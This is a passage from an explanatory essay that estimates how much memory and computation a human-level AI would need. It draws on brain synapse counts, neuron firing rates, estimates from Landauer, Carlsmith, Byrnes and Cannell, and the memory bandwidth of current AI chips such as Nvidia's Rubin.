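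Zheng and Meister make almost the same calculation but consider the result a vast overestimate. The calculation treats every possible combination of synaptic strengths as a working brain, and most combinations presumably wouldn't work.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out information that the brain stores in its pattern of connections. *On human nanoscale synaptome* allows 14 bytes, or 112 bits, to record which two neurons a synapse joins and at which of their terminals, which is 24 times as much as it takes to record the synapse's strength. But most of this information isn't learned, and a neuron can't connect to every other neuron, so the figure is a better measure of the storage needed for a map of the brain than of the brain's memory.

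Some researchers doubt that synapses store long-term memories. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists some of the evidence, much of it collected by the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman. Most of the spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, but memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the activity of genes in the cell nucleus may store memories instead, and describes part of this proposal as speculation. If something like this is right, multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can store doesn't give the brain's capacity. Estimates of how much people have learned would be unaffected, because they don't depend on where the brain stores what it learns.

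### How much people have learned

In *How much do people remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information human memory holds. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests such as multiple-choice questions. Because some correct answers would have been guesses, he measured how much better people did than they would have without seeing the material. He converted the results into bits and estimated that people add roughly two bits per second to long-term memory.

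At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits over 70 years. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and made separate estimates from how much people need to know for tasks that depend on memory. The results were all around 10⁹ bits, or about an eighth of a gigabyte. The synaptic capacity is about 470,000 times as large.

Zheng and Meister set an upper limit instead. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. They add 0.8 gigabytes for the human genome, as if every letter helped to specify the brain's wiring, and round the total to 5 gigabytes.

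In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information a 2022 language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this information would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that storing that much would mean permanently keeping 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too much.

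In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One was Kim Peek, an American said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that those books would come to about 3 gigabytes of compressed text, possibly much more. Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

| Estimate | Content (bits) | Approximate size | Capacity ÷ content |
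|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ | 0.1 GB | 470,000 |
| Zheng and Meister, upper limit | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 GB | 12,000 |
| Byrnes, original limit | 10¹¹ | 10 GB | 4,700 |
| Byrnes, corrected limit | 10¹² | 100 GB | 470 |

The stories about Peek are hard to reconcile with a throughput of 10 bits per second. At that rate, taking in 3 gigabytes would take 76 years without sleep, and Peek died at 58. If a book has half a million characters, at Shannon's one bit per character, 9,000 books come to 4.5 × 10⁹ bits, which would still take 14 years of nonstop reading. Zheng and Meister doubt such stories in general, because anyone with a photographic memory should easily win memory contests, and the champions' rates are close to 10 bits per second. Byrnes's higher limit is reasonable as a precaution, but the evidence for it is weak.

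Unconscious learning is a more serious problem for the low estimates, because people may absorb a great deal from what they see without being able to report it. In reply, Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to suit their surroundings. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even learning this change perfectly would have given them only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

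That calculation covers one simple fact that holds across the whole field of view. Knowing what thousands of different objects and faces look like must take far more information. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. If the brain kept one byte in every 100,000, it would have stored 10 gigabytes by the age of four, twice what Zheng and Meister allow for a century of life. Nobody knows the true fraction, so for a machine that has to recognise objects as well as reason about them, Byrnes's 100 gigabytes is a safer planning figure than Landauer's eighth of a gigabyte.

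### Whether a smaller memory needs more computation

A machine that needed only 100 gigabytes of memory would be far easier to build than one that had to store a number for every synapse. But Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, objected to Byrnes's original figure. In Byrnes's summary, the objection is that compressing memory that far would greatly increase the amount of computation. Similarly, someone who knows only the rules of multiplication has less to remember than someone who has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408, but has to work out the answer.

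Byrnes replied with a comparison to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If GPT-3's memory is compressed and the brain's is not, the brain should need much less computation for each thought. Byrnes took 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the cortex, assumed that a tenth of it does work like GPT-3's, and allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP.

He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 together take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The model therefore seemed to need only a tenth as much computation as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's objection predicts. But the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter gives about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which narrows the difference to about threefold.

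The comparison is too loose to be conclusive, because a thought isn't the same as one pass through a language model and the figure for the cortex is an estimate based on synapses. But it suggests that a compact memory need not require vastly more computation. Some ways of saving storage require no extra computation, since a computer can use one stored weight in many places.

Cannell also found it implausible that a language model stores a hundred times as much linguistic information as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes answered that people are more capable because they are better at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, not because of how much they have stored.

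### Why learning may need spare capacity

Even the highest estimate of content in the table is less than 1/400 of the synaptic capacity. This may be partly because synapses do calculations as well as store information. Byrnes points out that if the brain uses one learned fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to represent that fact. Some synapses may also be innate and store nothing learned, though he thinks this explains less than a factor of two of the gap.

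Learning may account for more. In his 2024 update, Byrnes wrote that he had not clearly distinguished useful information from the capacity to store it. A language model with 10¹¹ parameters trained on a single token would have an enormous capacity but would have learned almost nothing. He then suggested why a learner might need so much unused capacity.

Suppose a child hears the word "dog" while looking at a spaniel. The word could mean that particular animal, all dogs, anything with four legs, or something the animal is doing. A learner does better if it tracks many possible explanations at once, each with a small weight. If it kept only its best guess, it would lose the weak evidence for the others and might never notice when that evidence began to add up. Most of the explanations turn out to be wrong, so the learner's final knowledge takes up much less room than all the possibilities it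 considered.

The behaviour of artificial networks fits this account. Developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that some trained image-recognition networks contained a smaller network, often less than a fifth of the size, that could learn the task about as well by itself if it started from the same initial weights. But they had to train the large network first to find the small one.

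In 1986, Landauer speculated that a large surplus of capacity also lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. One of Byrnes's commenters proposed that the surplus helps the brain learn from limited experience and cope with noisy neurons. If so, a machine with reliable parts and far more training data could manage with less surplus capacity.

A trained system could then discard most of the capacity it used in training if it only had to apply what it had already learned. But human-level thought includes learning, so a machine that continues to learn as people do would need to keep some of that capacity free.

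## Converting synapses into operations per second

How much a machine has to store depends on what it has to know. How fast it has to work depends on how busy the brain's synapses are. Without the share of tissue that serves thought, the standard formula is

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per synaptic event.

Carlsmith works out a low and a high case for the whole brain:

low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 Hz × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

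high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 Hz × 100 FLOPs = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The working total of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and using it would lower his high case to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The formula covers only activity at synapses. Carlsmith separately estimates the compute needed to determine whether each neuron fires, for learning, and for the brain's other signals, and finds that these probably don't push the total outside the formula's range. He admits that he chose the low and high values loosely and rounded heavily.

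He combines this estimate with those from three other methods and concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, which leaves a real chance that the requirement lies in the millionfold range between the two figures. These probabilities are his personal judgement as a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that those experts may have leaned towards low figures.

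### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they can't keep it up, because spikes are expensive. After each one, the cell has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane using ATP, the molecule that supplies most of its energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie worked out how many spikes the human cortex could afford. On the figures that Carlsmith quotes from him, the cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute, or 5.7 × 10¹⁹ a second. About 13% of that goes on spiking, and one spike costs 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules:

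5.7 × 10¹⁹ × 0.13 ÷ (2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁹ spikes per second.

That is an average of 0.19 Hz per neuron across 16 billion neurons. Lennie himself estimated 0.16 Hz, and assumptions that all underestimated the energy used per spike raised his estimate only to 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

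Electrode recordings from living brains show neurons firing at rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. These recordings probably overstate the average rate, because researchers find neurons by their spikes and so miss the quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. AI Impacts settled on an average of 0.1 to 2 Hz, and Carlsmith on 0.1 to 1 Hz because he trusts the energy figures most. He considers an average of 10 Hz possible, but Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

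Strictly, the formula needs the average firing rate across synapses. This is not quite the same as the average across neurons, because a neuron that fires often but has few outgoing connections adds little to the synaptic average. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, therefore prefers 0.1 Hz over 1 Hz, because the fastest-firing cells in the cortex are small.

Older estimates mostly used higher rates. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed 10 Hz in 1989, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 Hz in 1998. Kurzweil used 200 calculations a second for each connection in 1999, which is closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average. His upper estimate from 2005 used a similar rate and added 1,000 calculations per event to account for complex interactions in the dendrites. The physicist Max Tegmark used 1 Hz in 2017.

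| Estimate | Synapses | Rate (Hz) | Operations per event | Published total (per second) | Same estimate at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | about 200 | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

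With the rate corrected, four of the five estimates fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil's later figure stays high only because it assumes 1,000 calculations per event. The agreement among the other four is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five estimates use the same formula and an error in it would affect them all.

### One operation per event, or a hundred

The simplest view is that each spike arriving at a synapse takes one operation, because a computer can imitate the spike's effect by adding the synaptic weight to a running total. The addition doesn't need high precision. If a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths, as the rat study suggested, 8 bits are more than enough to represent them, while a standard FLOP uses 32.

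A spike at a real synapse releases chemicals only some of the time, which a program can imitate with random numbers and little compute. The effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and its shape can change when that cell fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows at least 40 FLOPs for this and another 10 for learning. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high value to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave a margin.

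Learning is one of the least certain parts of the compute estimate, since nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. The usual training methods for artificial networks only double or triple the compute needed to run the network. Many of the brain's lasting changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But learning could require more compute if the brain also tunes its ion channels, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith it may. These gates in a neuron's membrane far outnumber its synapses.

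The brain's other signals probably add less. Chemicals that drift through the tissue act slowly and on many cells at once. By one estimate, a glial or other non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The whole calculation also assumes that a synapse costs nothing while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With steps of one millisecond,

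10¹⁴ synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

which equals Carlsmith's high case before adding any biological detail. Carlsmith regards the cost of idle synapses as an engineering problem, because hardware can skip them. Even so, this choice changes the answer by a factor of 1,000 or more, so two estimates can differ enormously without any disagreement about the brain.

### How hard a single neuron is to imitate

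A simulation also has to compute how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. This computation can matter even though synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, because a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, while the average synapse receives less than one spike per second. The table shows how much compute several models of a neuron require, based on Carlsmith's figures.

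| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

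The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how charged atoms flow through the membrane's channels. Eugene Izhikevich argues that his much shorter model can reproduce the same kinds of firing.

The last row comes from the best-known evidence that neurons are complicated. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A good match required a seven-layer network. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. When they removed these receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

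The large network does about 5.7 million multiply-adds in its first layer and 3.4 million in the other six for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. At two FLOPs per multiply-add, that is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The neuron had 1,278 inputs. If each receives one spike a second, the network uses about 16 million FLOPs per synaptic event, compared with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's formula.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons overstates the total, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells with only a few inputs each. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is still thousands of times Carlsmith's high case.

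There are several reasons to doubt that a thinking machine needs anything like this much. Beniaguev's team described their network's size as an upper limit, since a smaller one might be enough. They also trained it to reproduce the individual spikes of a model of a neuron, and neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues accounted for 94% of the variation in another detailed model's responses with a two-layer network. Predicting a system's behavior can also take far more computation than the system could be used to perform, as in Carlsmith's example of a supercomputer simulating a hurricane.

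Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that because dendrites form a branching tree, the places where signals combine in complicated ways can't outnumber the inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then does one 10-FLOP calculation to determine its output, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each do a similar calculation first, the total is 1,120. Even with a separate calculation for every input, the total would be only about eleven times the original.

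This argument works best if the machine processes every input at every time step anyway. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could still raise the compute required a hundredfold. The branches are also harder to dismiss because, in recordings from living rats, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Beniaguev's team proposed training a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons, though Christiano was very sceptical that the experiment would succeed. So far, the seven-layer network shows that dendrites may do a lot that simple models leave out, but it doesn't show that thinking depends on it.

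### Three cross-checks

Estimates that start somewhere other than the synapse could reveal a mistake in the formula.

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output travels to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, ten times a second. His experience with robot vision suggested that each report takes about 100 calculations:

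10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which he rounded to 100,000, giving 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's spikes use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending partly on whether one scales by neurons, mass or synapses. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence because the networks' designers weren't trying to make them as small as possible. The retina also learns less than the cortex and has fewer loops in its wiring, so even an exact figure for the retina might not scale to the whole brain.

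He tried the same approach with a network that recognises objects in photographs and got 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. He had to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same job, and he suggested that the two may be too different for that comparison to mean much.

Physics sets a limit of another kind. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most

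20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so a computer running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature could do no more than about 9 × 10²⁰ of them a second. The weak step is the conversion from bits to FLOPs, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing almost anything, and then the limit doesn't apply. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain works that way.

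The limit is probably far above the brain's actual rate. If the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second on 20 watts, each event uses about 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The limit is therefore evidence against the most extreme estimates, but it doesn't distinguish between estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second.

AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information around. It measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which comes from a test in which a computer follows links through a huge random network. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which at that ratio would correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

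This is hardly an independent check. AI Impacts measured the brain's TEPS as spikes passing through synapses, so it multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate, as the formula does. In effect, the method assigns 500 to 600 FLOPs to each synaptic event because that was the ratio in eight machines built for other purposes. That ratio has also changed as chips have changed. Christiano compared communication in another way and found that a V100, a graphics chip from 2017, moves data at least as fast as the brain, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The V100 compares less well on memory, since it would take thousands of them to store one byte for every synapse.

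### Doing the brain's tasks and copying the brain

All of these figures are for doing the brain's tasks, and copying a particular brain would take far more compute. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls a program a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation only if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

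The compute required depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which supplied these definitions, estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. Simulating a network of individual spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and including the cells' metabolism raises that to 10²⁵. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between those last two. The 2025 report's range of fifteen orders of magnitude reflects the same uncertainty.

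According to the 2025 report, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing speed does. Izhikevich ran into the memory limit early, because storing the synaptic weights of his large simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. His program instead recomputed the wiring at every step.

High estimates for emulating the brain don't imply that thinking requires as much compute. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same method to a computer chip. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, each of which can switch 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per switch and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Synapses may be like transistors in this respect, in which case the formula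 counts parts of an operation as whole operations. Some recordings suggest this, because they show that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways.

### Byrnes's case for 10¹⁴

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough for a machine that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have had about three years to make the machine efficient after learning how to build it.

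He starts from 10¹⁴ synapses firing at 0.1 to 1 Hz, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events a second, and allows one FLOP for each. He thinks even that may be too much, because on one plausible account, dendrites in the cortex perform only a few simple logical operations. He then divides by perhaps another 100, because running the brain's learning method directly should take less computation than simulating neurons. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers with far less computation than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for the figure of 100.

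In 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. In the 1990s, computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate the Super Nintendo console well enough to play its games. A programmer who later wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it on a 3,000-megahertz machine. That clock speed is 120 times higher, which is close to Byrnes's figure of 100, but a games console's circuits are unrelated to a brain's.

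His limit is about the speed of an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer with such a card would be enough. At the time, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, for an easier standard of human-level AI, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 3,000 times his limit.

One commenter objected that the card reaches its full speed only when multiplying large tables of mostly nonzero numbers, while most pairs of neurons in the brain aren't connected. A table with an entry for every possible connection would be mostly zeros and have at least 10¹⁵ entries, so running it 100 times a second would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is a serious problem for running the brain's own wiring on a graphics card, but it matters less to Byrnes's claim, since an efficient design could use different wiring.

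More broadly, biology may contain something important that the formula leaves out. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still couldn't simulate a worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Neurons in an owl's hearing system detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, more than a hundred times finer than the steps in a simulation that updates every millisecond. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, told Carlsmith that given such uncertainty, people should plan for the most demanding case.

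Carlsmith answers that not knowing how the brain learns isn't, by itself, a reason to expect a high figure. The worm is evidence for this, because a shortage of computing power isn't the main obstacle to simulating it. Still, Byrnes ranks unknown factors high among the reasons he might be wrong. He ranks one possibility higher, that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks for saving computation and make up for it with larger machines.

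Byrnes is probably right that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could be enough, but he goes too far in calling it a very conservative upper limit. At 1 Hz, 10¹⁴ synapses reach that limit with one FLOP per event, and ten FLOPs per event would require ten times the limit. The margin comes from the factor of 100, which is based on an analogy.

### How much the choice of tissue matters

Carlsmith includes the tissue for the body, senses and movement because he wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, and some tasks, such as calligraphy or neurosurgery, probably need the cerebellum. An estimate for a machine that only has to reason, use language, plan and learn can leave out some of this tissue.

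The table applies the formula to the narrow, middle and broad definitions of the tissue that serves thought. The low case uses 0.1 Hz and 1 FLOP per event, the central case 0.3 Hz and 10 FLOPs, and the high case 1 Hz and 100 FLOPs. The last column gives a separate estimate of the compute needed to determine when each neuron fires, using Izhikevich's model.

| Tissue | Synapses (× 10¹⁴) | Low (FLOP/s) | Central (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) | Firing decisions (FLOP/s) |
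|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: prefrontal cortex | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Middle: association cortex | 0.9 | 9 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Broad, without the cerebellum | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Broad, with the cerebellum | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Within any row, the high case is 1,000 times the low case, while changing which tissue is counted changes the result by a factor of 11 at most. Knowing exactly which tissue thought requires would therefore remove very little of the uncertainty. Most of it comes from the number of operations per synaptic event, where the plausible values differ by a factor of 100 and the seven-layer network would add several more orders of magnitude.

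If firing decisions account for most of the compute, leaving out the cerebellum cuts the total by a factor of five rather than by about a tenth. That factor is probably too high, because a granule cell should take less compute to simulate than a pyramidal cell.

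## How far fast hardware can replace many connections

An estimate in FLOP/s gives the number of operations a machine must do each second, but not the number of parts it needs to do them. Few neurons ever fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts a neuron's upper limit at about 1,000 spikes a second, which still makes the chip a million times faster. Signals in a wire travel at roughly half the speed of light, which is also about a million times faster than the 100 metres a second of the fastest nerve fibres.

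This speed could reduce the number of physical units, stored weights or total operations a machine needs. A machine can use far fewer units while still needing just as many weights and operations.

### One unit for a billion synapses

Suppose the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second and each takes one operation. The brain has a separate synapse for every connection, and at an average of 1 Hz each synapse is idle nearly all the time. An arithmetic unit that does 10⁹ operations a second doesn't have to wait for one synapse's next spike. It can read a weight, add it to the receiving neuron's running total, and go on to an event somewhere else. The machine then needs

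10¹⁴ events per second ÷ 10⁹ operations per second per unit = 10⁵ units,

and each unit stands in for a billion synapses. Engineers call this time-sharing. Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for a neuron to combine a few spikes and pass on the result. In that time one unit gets through ten million events, so sharing need not slow anything down.

Chips already have more units than this. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about AI hardware, used the rated speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip to calculate that it has about 564,000 units, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock tick.

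The machine still does 10¹⁴ operations a second, so faster chips don't lower an estimate in FLOP/s. The figure of 10⁵ units is a minimum, because a program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10⁸ units.

### Storing and reading the weights

A shared unit needs a different weight for every synapse it serves, so time-sharing saves no storage. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ weights take up 100 terabytes. Nvidia's current AI chip, Rubin, has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. Holding the weights would therefore take about 350 chips. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips with 20.7 terabytes in total, so five racks would be enough. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, enough to store the weights of about 200 brains.

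The chips also have to read the weights. Nvidia lowered Rubin's official memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026). At that rate, a chip needs 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. Its arithmetic is much faster, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second with 4-bit numbers. The table shows how many chips each requirement would take by itself.

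| Requirement for 10¹⁴ one-byte weights | Rubin chips |
|---|---|
| Do 10¹⁴ operations a second | 0.002 |
| Read each weight only when a spike arrives, at 1 Hz | 5 |
| Hold all the weights | 350 |
| Read every weight 100 times a second | 520 |
| Read every weight 1,000 times a second | 5,200 |

Arithmetic is by far the easiest requirement to meet, and it is the only one that an estimate in FLOP/s measures. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Cannell's figure that a chip from around 2022 could already do about 1,000 operations for every byte it could fetch. Rubin's ratings give about 2,600 operations per byte, though at lower numerical precision.

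Moving weights takes energy as well. Cannell estimates that sending one bit along a wire costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, and a large chip's main memory is about 3 centimetres from its arithmetic units. For the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network, one complete reading costs

10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules × (3 × 10⁷) nanometres = 3,000 joules.

Reading all the weights a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. A synapse computes where it stores its weight, so the brain has to send only the neurons' outputs over long distances, rather than the weights, which outnumber neurons by thousands to one.

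#### Reading only the active weights

Most of this bandwidth and power goes to reading weights that no spike has reached. If the machine fetches each weight only when a spike reaches it, an average of once per second, five chips have enough bandwidth and Cannell's 300 kilowatts drops to 3. Weights used this rarely could also go in slower, cheaper memory. Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists 1.5 terabytes of such memory for each conventional processor in a Rubin rack. With 36 of these processors per rack, two racks could hold all 100 terabytes.

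With sparse activity, the machine also has to determine where each spike goes. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, far more than the weight itself. If the wiring followed no pattern, storing these addresses would increase the total storage almost sixfold. A network with regular wiring avoids this, since the machine can calculate where each connection leads.

People seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. Byrnes imagines someone who looks at a painting and recognizes nothing in it until a friend mentions a silly drawing from their schooldays. If the brain compared the painting with everything in its memory, it would have found the match without the hint. Byrnes concludes that most stored information is dormant until a current thought leads to it. Many language models do something similar but cruder, passing each token through only a few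 of their many blocks of weights.

#### Serving many users at once

A company that runs one model for many people handles many requests together, so that the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to all of them. Producing a token for one user takes only about two operations per weight, while Rubin could do about 1,300 in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit weight. About 650 requests at a time would therefore keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

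In practice the gain is smaller because, as Jon Peddie Research explains, the chip must also read the data it has stored about the text so far, which is different for each user. Sharing also helps less when activity is sparse. If hundreds of users each need a different few blocks of weights, the chip ends up reading most of the blocks anyway.

Cannell applied the same idea to a whole brain. A single chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needed. A developer would need about 1,000 chips to hold the network, and could then run 1,000 copies of it on them, all sharing one set of weights. If each copy went on learning from its own experience, as people do, it would need its own weights, or at least a separate record of what had changed.

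#### Small fast memories

Designers can instead put a small memory right beside the arithmetic circuits. One such chip, the Groq 3, has about 500 megabytes of memory and can read it at 80 terabytes a second, according to Hashrate Index. It could read its entire memory about 160,000 times a second, compared with about 67 times for Rubin. But storing 100 terabytes would take about 200,000 of these chips.

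Cannell expects that any machine with a fixed energy budget will have to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and argues that the large, slow one is better for a learner. By his estimate, a person's senses deliver about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime after compression, and the brain's synapses can store about as many. He doubts this is a coincidence, but the match may mean little, because estimates of how much people actually learn are hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times lower than the synapses' capacity.

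Even the highest of those lower estimates, 100 gigabytes, fits on one Rubin chip, which could read all of it 190 times a second. Byrnes originally argued that a gaming card with a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second was enough, because it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. His corrected limit of 100 gigabytes is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold, and at that bandwidth it could be read only ten times a second. His conclusion then depends much more on most of the memory being dormant.

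### Using one weight in many places

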